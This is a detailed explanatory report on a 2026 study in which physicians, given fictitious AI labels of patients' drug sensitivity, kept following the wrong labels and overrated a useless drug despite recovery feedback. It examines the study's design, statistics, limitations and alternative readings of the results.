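# The July 2026 study of physicians who trusted incorrect AI patient classifications

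## What the study asked and the ideas needed to follow it

In July 2026 Vinas, Blanco and Matute, three researchers at Spanish universities, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians kept trusting an AI's classification of patients while the patients' recoveries contradicted it. They ran two online experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second. The physicians read that an AI had classified each of 60 fictitious patients as either "highly" or "lowly" sensitive to a drug, then decided for each patient whether to give it. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well in both groups, yet the physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. In the second the drug had no effect, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0 out of 100, but the physicians rated it at 68 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47 for the other.

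The patients and the AI were both fictitious. The researchers labelled thirty patients highly sensitive and thirty lowly sensitive, and told the physicians only that an AI agent had done the sorting. The supposed AI provided only these labels and gave no advice on whether to use the drug, although a headline used the phrase "treatment recommendation" for what the physicians trusted, and the paper itself sometimes refers to the AI's "recommendation". A physician could believe that a patient was lowly sensitive and still give the drug, reasoning that a small chance of benefit is better than none. This report calls the patients labelled highly sensitive "high-label patients" and the rest "low-label patients".

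### The authors and the publication

All three authors study how people learn about causes and effects, and none of them works in a medical department. Aranzazu Vinas is in the Department of Economics and Management at the University of the Basque Country. Fernando Blanco is a social psychologist at the University of Granada. Helena Matute is professor of experimental psychology at the University of Deusto and heads a laboratory there that studies learning, cognitive biases, pseudoscience and, more recently, relations between people and AI. Her earlier publications include experiments on how rats learn from competing signals. Matute supervised Blanco's doctorate at Deusto, which he completed in 2008 with a thesis on realism and illusion in judgments of contingency, according to the University of Granada's *Fernando Blanco Bregón* page. In 2025 the three published a study of how to weaken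 mistaken beliefs about causes. A short explanation of how to evaluate the evidence worked better than paying people for correct answers, according to CIMCYC, Blanco's research centre at Granada.

The physicians did a version of a laboratory task that Matute's group had used for years with students and internet users. It left out nearly everything a doctor would normally know about a patient. This let the researchers tightly control the evidence each participant could see, but it also made the task very different from hospital practice.

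*PLOS Digital Health*, an open-access journal, received the manuscript on 15 October 2025, accepted it on 21 May 2026 and published it on 9 July 2026. Vinas and colleagues list public grants from Spain's science ministry and state research agency, the European Union's regional development fund and the Basque Government, along with a ministry fellowship for Vinas. They state that the funders had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and they declare no competing interests. They registered a plan for each experiment in advance and put their data and materials online, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

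### The question: do physicians correct a wrong classification?

A patient classification system sorts patients into categories according to the care they need. In emergency department triage, for example, a nurse assesses each person who arrives and assigns a level of urgency, which determines who sees a doctor at once and who waits. Everyone who sees the patient afterwards starts from that category. If the nurse classifies a heart attack as a minor complaint, one of them has to notice the error.

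AI systems now do some of this sorting, using symptoms and other patient characteristics. Some researchers try to predict which patients will respond to a drug, for instance by estimating a tumour's sensitivity to treatment from routine tissue images, and the labels in the experiments imitate such predictions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts AI systems with the laboratory analysers that doctors are used to. An analyser supplies a number for the clinician to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies an interpretation that goes straight into the clinician's deliberation. Sánchez concludes that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a clinician performs with it, so researchers have to test the two together.

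An AI system can misclassify patients when, for example, developers train it on data from one fairly uniform population and a hospital uses it on a more varied one. People usually expect a human to catch such mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses such as healthcare. Vinas and colleagues point out that much of the encouraging research on people working with AI used systems that seldom erred. They asked whether physicians notice that an AI is wrong when the outcomes of the physicians' own decisions show it.

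The study tests learning from results and leaves medical knowledge almost entirely aside. A radiologist who doubts a computer's mark on a scan can look at the scan again, but the physicians in these experiments had no medical history or test results to consult, and the disease was fictional. They could check the AI's labels only through outcome feedback, a message after each decision showing whether the patient had recovered.

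Earlier research gave reasons to expect either answer. Vinas and colleagues cite research in which experts filter out irrelevant information better than novices and make fewer errors, and other research in which clinicians show the same biases as everyone else. The same three authors had already given the task to anonymous internet users in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), and those participants believed the wrong classification. The open question was whether medical training would change the outcome. The researchers predicted that physicians would believe the wrong classification too, and the result that made news matched their prediction.

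### Contingency: how well the drug really works

To say that the physicians misjudged the drug, one needs a correct answer to compare them with. Vinas and colleagues take theirs from a standard measure in the psychology of causal learning, the contingency between a possible cause and an outcome. For a drug, it is the recovery rate among patients who receive the drug minus the recovery rate among patients who do not. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, a review of their group's experiments, write it as

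Δp = P(O|C) − P(O|¬C) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here P(O|C) is the probability of the outcome (recovery) when the cause (the drug) is present, and P(O|¬C) is the probability of the outcome when the cause is absent. The letters a to d count the four kinds of patient that a doctor can meet. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to ten patients and withholds it from ten others, with these results:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
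|---|---|---|
| Drug given | a = 7 | b = 3 |
| Drug withheld | c = 2 | d = 8 |

Patients recover 70% of the time with the drug and 20% of the time without it, so the contingency is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Of every seven treated patients who recover, about two would have recovered anyway, and the drug accounts for the other five. The researchers programmed these rates into the first experiment for both high-label and low-label patients.

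The subtraction is simple but easy to forget in practice. In an example from Matute and colleagues, 80 of 100 patients recover after taking a pill, and 80 of 100 also recover without it. The contingency is zero, but anyone who watches only the people taking the pill sees mostly recoveries. The drug in the second experiment also had zero contingency, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not the physician gave it.

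A contingency does not always reveal a cause. For example, a good drug can look bad if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute make the general point in *When Success Is Not Enough* (2020) that causes and effects go together unless a third factor masks the connection, and that a randomised controlled trial allows a fair comparison. The experiments with physicians had no such third factor, because a computer program decided each recovery by taking account only of whether the patient had received the drug. The contingency was therefore the drug's true effect, and the researchers multiplied it by 100 to get the correct effectiveness rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

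A doctor who gives the drug to every patient never fills in the bottom row of the table, and so has no second rate to subtract. In these experiments the physicians chose whom to treat, so each physician's choices determined how much of that row they saw.

### Causal illusion: seeing an effect where there is none

A causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. Matute and colleagues trace it to the simple intuition that if you take a pill and then feel better, the pill works. They note that 34% of Europeans believed homeopathy works, although many reports have found no benefit beyond placebo.

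Psychologists have long studied the illusion with much the same task. Participants imagine that they are doctors and see a series of fictitious patients, usually 40 to 50, some of whom take a drug and some of whom recover. At the end they rate the drug from 0 to 100. Participants in the passive version watch what other people have decided, while those in the active version, which the physicians did, decide whether each patient gets the drug.

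People are often fairly accurate at judging whether a drug works, and their errors come under two known conditions, a high recovery rate and frequent use of the drug. When a drug does nothing, participants are more inclined to credit it if 75% of patients recover than if 25% do, because they see more recoveries that happen to follow a dose. Matute and colleagues connect this with the popularity of alternative medicine for back pain, which often clears up by itself. A useless drug also looks better to people who see it given to 75% of patients than to people who see it given to 25%. The effect is strongest when both rates are high, because coincidences are then most common. Vinas and colleagues set the recovery rate in their second experiment at 70% for this reason. The experiment therefore tests judgement under conditions that favour the illusion, and its ratings should not be taken as an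 estimate of how often doctors misjudge drugs in general.

Matute and colleagues give little reason to think that physicians who rely on intuition are immune to causal illusions. They compare these illusions to optical ones, which do not depend on intelligence or personality, and mention that trained scientists form superstitions in daily life. In their view, people can protect themselves by deliberately using scientific method, which means looking at what happens without the supposed cause and collecting about as many cases without it as with it. Medical training covers controlled trials in some depth, and the experiments bear directly on whether doctors apply this method unprompted to a series of individual patients.

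### Automation bias and confirmation bias

A causal illusion can explain why someone believes in a useless drug, but it does not by itself explain why the physicians believed in it more for one group than for the other, since the program treated the groups identically. Vinas and colleagues use two further biases to explain that difference.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes clinicians accepting the machine's guidance and no longer looking for evidence to confirm it, perhaps handing responsibility for the decision to the machine. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types, described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026). A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite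 contrary information, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Errors of omission could not arise in the experiments because every patient carried a label. Even a physician who withheld the drug from a low-label patient was acting on a label that supposedly came from the AI.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour information that fits what one already believes. The 2019 article describes a doctor who gives too much weight to findings that support the presumed diagnosis and ignores those that count against it. Vinas and colleagues use the term for a problem that arises earlier, when the physician gathers the evidence. A physician who expects the drug to work in high-label patients gives it mostly to them, and so sees far fewer treated patients in the other group. Such a physician may weigh every observation honestly and still go wrong, because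 the observations themselves are lopsided.

In the proposed explanation, the physician accepts the label because it comes from an automated system, and so treats high-label patients more often. Many of them recover, some because of the drug and some who would have recovered anyway, but every recovery after a dose looks like a success for the drug. Fewer low-label patients receive a dose, so fewer of their recoveries follow one. The drug therefore seems less effective in that group, and the physician's own experience appears to confirm the label.

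Vinas and colleagues offer this chain as a likely explanation of the behaviour, but they did not measure each link separately. They recorded the treatment rate, meaning the share of patients in each group who got the drug, and the effectiveness judgment for each group at the end. The first link, automation bias, is the least secure. It requires a machine, but internet users in the 2025 study had also followed a wrong classification that the researchers had not explicitly presented as the work of an AI. Neither experiment with physicians included a comparison group who received the same labels from a human colleague, so the results cannot separate trust in an AI from trust in labels from any source.

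## How the two experiments were run

Each physician took part online and began by reading instructions. Vinas and colleagues asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug that was still in development and not yet proven to work. The instructions also explained that patients the AI labeled "high" should have a better chance of improving on the drug than patients it labeled "low". A control question at the end checked that the physicians had paid attention.

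### The task

Each physician then saw the 60 patients one at a time, in random order. All the patients had "Lyndsay syndrome". The researchers invented both the disease and the drug so that no physician could draw on past experience. For each patient, the physician saw only the diagnosis and the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately saw whether the patient had healed.

After the last patient, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group. Both questions appeared on one screen in random order, with a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) through 50 (moderately effective) to 100 (completely effective). These effectiveness judgments and the treatment rates are the study's two main measures.

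In Experiment 1, the physicians then completed a sentence about the AI's classification of the patients by choosing one of five answers, from "very unreliable" to "very reliable". They also filled in the General Attitudes toward AI Scale, a published questionnaire with twelve positive and eight negative items, each rated from 1 to 5 for agreement. Vinas and colleagues expected the label to influence physicians more if they liked AI or found this one reliable. They found no such link and left these questions out of Experiment 2. The reliability question came after all 60 outcomes, so it measured what the physicians thought of the AI by the end, and nobody asked how much they had trusted it at the start.

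### The recovery rates

The computer program applied the same recovery rates to both labels:

| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without the drug | Correct effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Experiment 2 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Only the recovery rate of untreated patients differed between the experiments. A physician who gave the drug to all 60 patients would therefore have seen about 42 recoveries in either experiment and could not have told whether the drug worked.

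Vinas and colleagues set both recovery rates at 70% because frequent coincidences between a dose and a recovery encourage a causal illusion. They wanted a laboratory model of what they call a pseudomedicine, a treatment that someone presents as potentially useful although no evidence supports it. At that rate, a physician who treated 20 patients would see about 14 recover. The drug would have been equally useless with both rates at 20%, but about 16 of the 20 patients would have stayed ill, and the drug would have looked ineffective.

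### The participants

Vinas and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for studies. They admitted only people who spoke fluent English, worked as doctors in the healthcare sector and had not taken part in the group's earlier experiments. Because they had not used Prolific's filter for professions before, they also asked participants "Do you work in the healthcare sector?" and "Do you work as a doctor?" Anyone who answered no to either question would have been excluded, but nobody did.

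| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 120 | 121 |
| Failed the question on the instructions | 6 | 3 |
| Failed the attention check in the AI questionnaire | 9 | no questionnaire |
| Analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Mean age | 38.6 years | 36.6 years |
| Mean professional experience | 13.1 years | 10.6 years |
| Most common specialty | General medicine (28) | General medicine (34) |
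| Next most common | Paediatrics (9) | Internal medicine (13) |

Because of technical errors, Experiment 2 recruited one more person than planned. It also lacked the second attention check used in Experiment 1. Nine people in Experiment 1 passed the first check but failed the second, so a similar share of inattentive people probably stayed in the Experiment 2 sample.

The article misreports the gender distribution of the second sample. It lists 58 women and 47 men, a total of 105, but the analysis included 118 people. The same numbers appear for Experiment 1, where they match the sample size, so someone probably copied the line and forgot to update it. The error does not affect the main analyses, which do not use gender.

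The researchers chose the sample size based on their budget. Before collecting data for Experiment 1, they calculated that 120 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (f = 0.129, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small). The calculation was for an interaction between two factors, which is odd because the experiment varied only the label. This matters little in practice because the differences they found were large.

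The researchers registered their plan for Experiment 1 on the website AsPredicted, specifying the grounds for excluding people and a repeated-measures analysis of variance as the main statistical test. In the article, they report a paired t-test instead, which they describe as equivalent and simpler to report. The two tests always give the same p-value when each person supplies two measurements, so the switch did not let the researchers choose a more favorable result.

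### Criticisms of the design

Nobody verified that the participants were doctors. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people seldom misremember or deceive themselves about objective facts such as their profession, specialty and years of experience. They also asked about profession in addition to Prolific's own questionnaire. These points address honest mistakes better than deliberate lies, since someone who claimed to be a doctor to enter a study would make the same claim twice. The reported ages offer some reassurance, because mean age minus mean experience suggests that careers began at about 26 on average in both samples. Still, false claims would matter more here than in most studies. Lay people had followed the wrong labels in the group's earlier work, so any impostors would have pushed the results towards what the researchers predicted.

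Other researchers have recruited physicians more directly. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues emailed staff and residents at US and Canadian hospitals and enlisted 265 physicians for an experiment on reading chest X-rays.

A second complaint is that the task bears little resemblance to medicine. The physicians lacked the usual information about a patient and could only give or withhold one drug. Vinas and colleagues concede that their materials may be too artificial and simple to support strong claims about real decisions, and they advise caution until someone runs more realistic studies. They say they needed the simple design to get a clear causal result, because differences in what the physicians knew about the disease could otherwise have affected their choices. That is a valid reason, but the design also made the label the only thing that distinguished one patient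 from another, and a participant might reasonably suppose that the researchers had put it there for a reason.

The task also gave physicians little reason to withhold the drug. The article mentions no side effects and no price for a dose. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, which reports the internet version that the task builds on, gave participants a budget and instructions to heal as many patients as possible, a goal that typically strengthens causal illusions. The 2026 article mentions neither a budget nor such a goal. A physician in Experiment 1 who wanted patients to recover, rather than to find out whether the drug worked, had good reason to treat freely.

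The samples also provide little evidence about which doctors are most at risk. Vinas and colleagues note that they tested only medical qualification and did not ask about research training. They suggest that physicians used to running experiments might be more willing to test the AI's labels against the patients' recoveries. Apart from general medicine, no specialty had more than 13 people in either sample, which is too few to compare specialties.

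Vinas and colleagues deliberately did not tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI, because the way researchers describe a system can change how much people trust it. They assume that participants probably took the AI to be validated and free of errors, and they think it quite possible that physicians would have given more weight to the recoveries if the instructions had called it experimental. They still find it worrying that participants overlooked evidence in front of them. The instructions cast doubt on the drug but not on the labels. The wording of the labels in Experiment 2 may have added to the problem. Calling a patient "highly sensitive" to a drug implies that the drug has an effect, so the physicians had a hint that it worked before they treated anyone.

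In Experiment 2 the correct answer, 0, was the lowest point on the rating scale, so participants could err only by answering too high. Vinas and colleagues do not discuss this problem. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) tested its effect in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*. Their participants observed a light and an electric shock that were unrelated, then rated the connection between them. Half used a scale from 0 to 100. The other half used a scale from −100 to 100, where negative ratings meant that the light prevented the shock. When light and shock were both frequent, the average rating was 57 on the one-sided scale and 39 on the two-sided one. When each occurred half the time, the averages were 43 and 17.

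People avoid the ends of scales, and anyone answering at random will average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some researchers prefer the one-sided version because participants might be confused by the idea that a medicine could make patients worse, but Ng and colleagues reply that an experimental drug could easily do that. They found the illusion on both of their scales, so the scale alone is unlikely to explain why physicians overrated the useless drug, though it probably contributed to the size of the effect. The gap between the two groups of patients is more reliable, because each physician rated both groups on the same scale.

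A physician could also have understood "effective" differently from the researchers, as the share of treated patients who get better. That physician would answer 70 for both labels in both experiments.

### The missing comparisons

The design shows that the labels caused the difference in how physicians treated and judged the two patient groups, because every physician saw both labels and the program handled both groups the same way. To show more than that, the researchers would have needed other groups of physicians.

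One such group would have seen the same patients with no labels. If physicians in Experiment 1 would have given unlabelled patients the drug 90% of the time, about as often as they gave it to high-label patients, then almost the only effect of the AI's error was to deprive low-label patients of a useful treatment. If they would have given it 70% of the time, a rate between those for the two labelled groups, then the labels also led physicians to treat high-label patients more often. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, compared physicians who saw AI advice with unaided physicians and measured how much more often the first group chose the treatments the advice mentioned.

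The gap matters even more for the useless drug because people overrate such drugs even without labels. Nobody can say how much of the physicians' overrating the AI added. A rough comparison suggests that it may have added little on average. The physicians' two ratings in Experiment 2, 68 and 47, have a mean of 57, the same as Ng and colleagues found on their one-sided scale when the light and the shock were both frequent. Those participants were lay people judging a different problem, so the match may be a coincidence. But it fits the idea that the labels raised one rating and lowered the other, while the frequent recoveries caused the illusion.

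The experiments with physicians did not include a group that received correct labels, with a program that made the drug work better in high-label patients. Without that group, the study cannot show whether physicians learned anything from the recoveries. Physicians who saw incorrect labels rated the drug 18 or 20 points higher for high-label patients. If the difference had been 40 points with correct labels, the recoveries would have moved the physicians who saw incorrect labels a long way towards the truth, though not all the way. If it had been about 20 points in both cases, physicians would have been ignoring the outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute listed the lack of a test with correct classifications among the limitations of their 2025 study and left it for future research.

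The study also had no group of physicians who received the same labels from a human colleague. Gaube and colleagues made this kind of comparison. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two. Wrong advice made their diagnoses worse, and the supposed source made no significant difference. The radiologists among the participants rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just the same.

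Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues found something similar in a more recent study of lay participants, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025). They asked 46 people to accept or reject advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. Participants agreed with the advice about equally often whether it supposedly came from an AI or from other participants, but they took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond when it supposedly came from the AI. The researchers interpret the delay as extra caution.

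Other studies do find that the source of advice affects how much people rely on it, but they disagree about the direction. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a paper on how AI agents respond to false advice, calls the question unsettled in its literature review. Some of the work it cites predicts that people rely more on algorithms than on other people, and some predicts that they forgive a machine's errors less readily. One study found that people penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate. If physicians behave that way, labels from a trusted colleague might have misled them more than the AI's did.

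Vinas and colleagues write that the presence of an AI recommendation "could increase" the influence of a wrong classification, but their evidence does not establish that it does. A fairly simple further experiment could test this by using the same 60 patients and the same two labels and changing one sentence in the instructions.

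## What the physicians did and what they concluded

The table shows the average treatment rates and effectiveness judgments that Vinas and colleagues report for the two experiments. The standard deviations in brackets measure how much individual physicians varied around each average.

| | High-label patients | Low-label patients | Gap | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: treatment rate | 0.893 (0.156) | 0.557 (0.298) | 0.336 | 0.912 |
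| Experiment 1: effectiveness judgment (correct answer 50) | 69.5 (14.7) | 51 (24.3) | 18.5 | 0.702 |
| Experiment 2: treatment rate | 0.783 (0.218) | 0.368 (0.309) | 0.415 | 0.947 |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness judgment (correct answer 0) | 67.6 (16.6) | 47.2 (24.7) | 20.4 | 0.685 |

If the labels had made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

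In Experiment 1, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for low-label patients at 51 on average, almost exactly the correct answer of 50. They overrated it by about 20 points for the other group. Yet the low-label patients were worse off, because the physicians withheld the drug from 44% of them despite rating it, on average, as moderately effective for them.

However, the physicians may not have worked out the right answer for low-label patients. Their individual judgments varied so much that 27 and 75 are both within one standard deviation of the average, and random guesses would also average 50.

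In Experiment 2, both judgments were far too high, by 68 points for high-label patients and 47 for low-label patients. The size of these errors is more informative than Vinas and colleagues' statistical test showing that both averages exceed zero, because almost any set of answers on a scale that starts at 0 would pass that test.

Between the first experiment and the second, the correct answer fell by 50 points, while the average judgments fell by only 2 and 4 points, which could easily be chance. Treatment rates fell more, from 89% to 78% for high-label patients and from 56% to 37% for low-label patients, and drops that large are unlikely to be chance. This comparison is weaker than the one between labels because different physicians took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that their treatment choices responded to patients' outcomes. In Experiment 2, a physician who withheld the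 drug usually saw the patient recover anyway, and so had less reason to treat the next one. Vinas and colleagues write that participants "seemed to neglect" the recoveries, which describes the final ratings better than the treatment choices.

### How many physicians the labels misled

An effect size compares a gap with the variation between people. Every physician treated and rated both groups, so each has an individual gap. For paired data like these, *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* recommends dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of the individual gaps, and the values in the table fit that formula. In Experiment 1, for example, the average gap in judgments was 18.5 points and the standard deviation of the individual gaps was about 26 points, which gives a d of 0.7.

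By the usual benchmarks, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the labels had a large effect on treatment and a medium to large effect on judgments. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a 2013 primer, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same field.

Vinas and colleagues write that "most participants" failed to use the recoveries to override the AI, and that most came to believe that the useless drug worked. But they report averages, spreads and statistical tests, not the share of physicians who were misled. An average gap of 20 points could mean that every physician rated the drug 20 points higher for high-label patients, or that half of them rated it 40 points higher and the other half made no distinction.

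The published figures support the claim about the useless drug. Cantelli's inequality limits how many numbers in any set can lie far below their average. By this rule, at most six of the 118 physicians in Experiment 2 could have given the correct answer of 0 for high-label patients, and more than half must have rated the drug above 50. Up to 25 could have answered 0 for low-label patients.

The same rule gives a much weaker result for the labels. It guarantees only that about a third of the physicians in each experiment rated the drug higher for high-label patients. If the individual gaps followed a bell curve, that share would be about three quarters, and about four fifths would have treated high-label patients more often. The true distribution cannot be a perfect bell curve, because the scale has ends and some physicians probably gave both groups the same rating. The labels probably swayed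 most of the physicians, but the article does not show this. Vinas and colleagues put their data online, so anyone could count how many physicians were swayed.

Physicians who treated high-label patients more often tended to treat low-label patients less often. The gaps between each physician's two treatment rates vary more than they would if the rates were unrelated, which implies a correlation of about −0.24 in Experiment 1 and −0.36 in Experiment 2. The physicians therefore varied more in how differently they treated the two groups than in how often they prescribed overall.

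A study of lay people gives another reason to look beyond averages. In *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024), 300 British adults saw a long series of fictitious patients and rated a useless drug several times. A computer sorted the participants by how their ratings changed. About 77% kept a high rating throughout, while 23% started lower and reduced their ratings as the evidence accumulated. If physicians divide similarly, the averages in the table describe neither group well.

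### Trust in the AI did not predict who followed it

In Experiment 1 the labels did not sway physicians more if they trusted AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

After treating all 60 patients, the physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Because the labels did not predict who would recover, this rating is the most direct sign that many physicians had not noticed the error. On the general questionnaire, they averaged 3.7 for positive attitudes to AI and 2.9 for negative ones. Physicians with more positive attitudes also tended to rate this AI as more reliable (a correlation of 0.37), so the answers were not purely random.

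Neither measure explained whom the physicians treated. Those who called the AI unreliable distinguished between the two groups about as much as those who called it reliable (p = 0.843). The result for positive attitudes was closer to the conventional threshold of 0.05 but did not reach it (p = 0.073).

This null result is somewhat uncertain. The prediction concerned the gap in effectiveness judgments, but the article gives test results only for treatment rates and reports without figures that the judgments showed no link either. The degrees of freedom suggest that the reliability analysis included 99 physicians rather than 105, a difference the article does not explain. A sample of 105 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.27 or stronger, so the study could have missed a weaker link.

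Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may hold unconscious attitudes to technology that differ from what they report, and recommend measuring these in future. A simpler possibility is that trust in AI had little effect on how the physicians responded. The instructions explained what the labels meant, and physicians could act on that explanation whatever their opinion of AI.

### Treatment rates and judgments rose together

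Vinas and colleagues also checked whether physicians who gave the drug more often to a group rated it higher for that group. The correlations were:

| | High-label patients | Low-label patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.147 (not significant) | 0.400 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.234 | 0.568 |

A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The link was clear for low-label patients, where variation in treatment rate was associated with 16% of the variation in judgments in Experiment 1 and 32% in Experiment 2. It was weak for high-label patients, probably in part because nearly all the physicians treated them most of the time, especially in Experiment 1, so treatment rates varied little.

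Vinas and colleagues think the number of doses physicians gave shaped their judgments, because a physician who gives fewer doses sees fewer recoveries to credit to the drug. They acknowledge that their design cannot prove this, because the physicians chose how often to treat.

Physicians could instead have treated more often because they already believed in the drug. García-Arch and colleagues found evidence that belief came first. Their participants watched patients whose treatment they did not control, and only later decided for themselves who got the drug. Those who had kept a high rating of the drug then gave it to 71% of patients, while those who had lowered their rating gave it to 40%.

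The correlation could also come from a third factor, how seriously a physician takes the labels. A physician who takes them seriously may treat low-label patients less and rate the drug lower for them, without either causing the other. The correlation would then appear even if that physician learned nothing from the recoveries.

Vinas and colleagues draw some support from their own 2025 study, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, in which they randomly assigned lay participants to a tight or a generous budget. Participants with a tight budget gave fewer doses to low-label patients and rated the drug lower for them, and a statistical analysis suggested that the doses accounted for the budget's whole effect on the ratings. Because the budgets were assigned at random, prior belief in the drug cannot explain why one group treated less.

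The same study also shows that the labels influenced participants' judgments partly through something other than the number of doses. In its first experiment, participants with a generous budget treated the two groups at rates that did not differ significantly, but still rated the drug as clearly more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive.

The link between doses and judgments also seems to depend on what people expect. In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, participants decided how often to use a possible cause. In the control group, those who used it more rated it higher, but this pattern did not appear in a group with different expectations about how common the outcome would be. Each group had only about 30 people, so the contrast needs confirmation.

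### What the ratings may have measured

The physicians' errors are as large as the table suggests only if the physicians understood the scale as the researchers did. Vinas and colleagues scored each answer against the contingency, the difference between the two recovery rates, but did not tell the physicians to calculate it. Each physician had to decide what the label at 50, "moderately effective", meant.

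The drug in Experiment 1 produced one extra recovery for every two patients treated. Few real medicines do so well, so a physician who compared it with everyday drugs might reasonably have called it more than moderately effective. In that case, a physician who gave a judgment of 70 would have understood the evidence but described it generously.

People may also judge a drug by the proportion of symptoms it removes. Blanco and Matute found signs of this in *When Success Is Not Enough*. They asked lay participants to imagine having headaches and to follow a diary of 20 days without a drug and 20 days with it. In one group the drug reduced the share of days with a headache from 80% to 20%, and in another from 40% to 10%. The contingency was twice as large in the first group, yet both groups rated the drug about equally, apparently because it had removed three quarters of the headaches in both.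 A third group, whose headaches fell from 80% to 50%, rated it lower.

Doctors call this proportional measure relative risk reduction. In Experiment 1 the drug reduced the share of patients who stayed ill from 80% to 30%, a relative reduction of 62.5%. If 62.5 is the correct answer, the physicians overrated the drug by 7 points for high-label patients and underrated it by 11.5 for low-label patients, so neither judgment was almost perfect. The choice of measure makes no difference in Experiment 2, because the drug was useless and scores zero on both.

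A third possibility is that some physicians in both experiments reported how often patients got better after taking the drug, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. The high-label judgments of 69.5 and 67.6 are both within the margin of error of 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This is an inference, since nobody asked the physicians how they chose their answers, but it would explain why the judgments barely changed between the experiments, which differed only in the recovery rate of untreated patients.

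Studies of lay people make the inference more plausible. García-Arch and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many without it. Among those who kept a high rating, the rating rose steeply with the estimate for recovery with the drug (a slope of 0.69) and hardly fell with the estimate for recovery without it (−0.14). Ng and colleagues found that people can fail to subtract one rate from the other even when they know both. Participants who had seen equal numbers of cases with and without the supposed cause estimated both rates fairly accurately but still believed in a connection that did not exist.

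But the physicians could also have turned the labels into numbers, choosing something near 70 for "highly sensitive" and something near 50 for "lowly sensitive", which would also keep their judgments the same in both experiments. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the task with only 40% of patients recovering after taking the drug. Physicians who base their ratings on the recoveries they see should then give ratings near 40 for patients labeled highly sensitive, while those who translate the label should stay near 70.

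None of these readings explains why the physicians' answers differed between the two label groups. A physician who reported recovery after treatment should have answered about 70 for both groups, but the average for low-label patients was about 20 points lower. Contingency and proportional reduction also give the same answer for both groups. Doubts about the scale therefore weaken the claim that the physicians greatly overrated the drug, but not the finding that a false label changed their judgment of it.

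In their headache study, Blanco and Matute asked participants to estimate how often the symptoms would occur with the drug and how often without it. Asking the physicians the same two questions at the end of each experiment would have shown whether they misjudged how many untreated patients recovered, or knew the figure and left it out of their rating.

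## What the recovery data could have taught them

An average physician in Experiment 2 saw enough recoveries to learn that the drug was not highly effective, but too few to be confident that the labels were wrong. The physicians saw 60 outcomes, one after another. To turn these into recovery rates, they had to keep count of the treated and untreated patients under each label, and of how many in each of those four groups recovered. Vinas and colleagues nonetheless write that they gave participants the recovery rates, which they describe as exactly the information needed to see the AI's mistake.

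### What an average physician saw

The article does not report these counts, so the table gives estimates. They come from multiplying the article's average treatment rate for each label by the 30 patients with that label, then applying the recovery rates that the researchers programmed.

| Expected counts | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | All recoveries |
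|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, high-label | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 (65%) |
| Experiment 1, low-label | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 (48%) |
| Experiment 2, high-label | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21.0 (70%) |
| Experiment 2, low-label | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 (70%) |

In Experiment 1, the average physician treated about 27 of 30 high-label patients and 17 of 30 low-label patients. About 65% of the high-label patients recovered, compared with 48% of the low-label patients. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the whole gap came from the physician's choice to give it to ten more high-label patients.

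Anyone who compared only the groups' overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated patients with treated patients (70% recovered under either label) and untreated with untreated (20% under either). In Experiment 1, recovery rates were equal only in these like-for-like comparisons, although Vinas and colleagues write in their discussion that "the rate of healing was equal independently of the type of patient".

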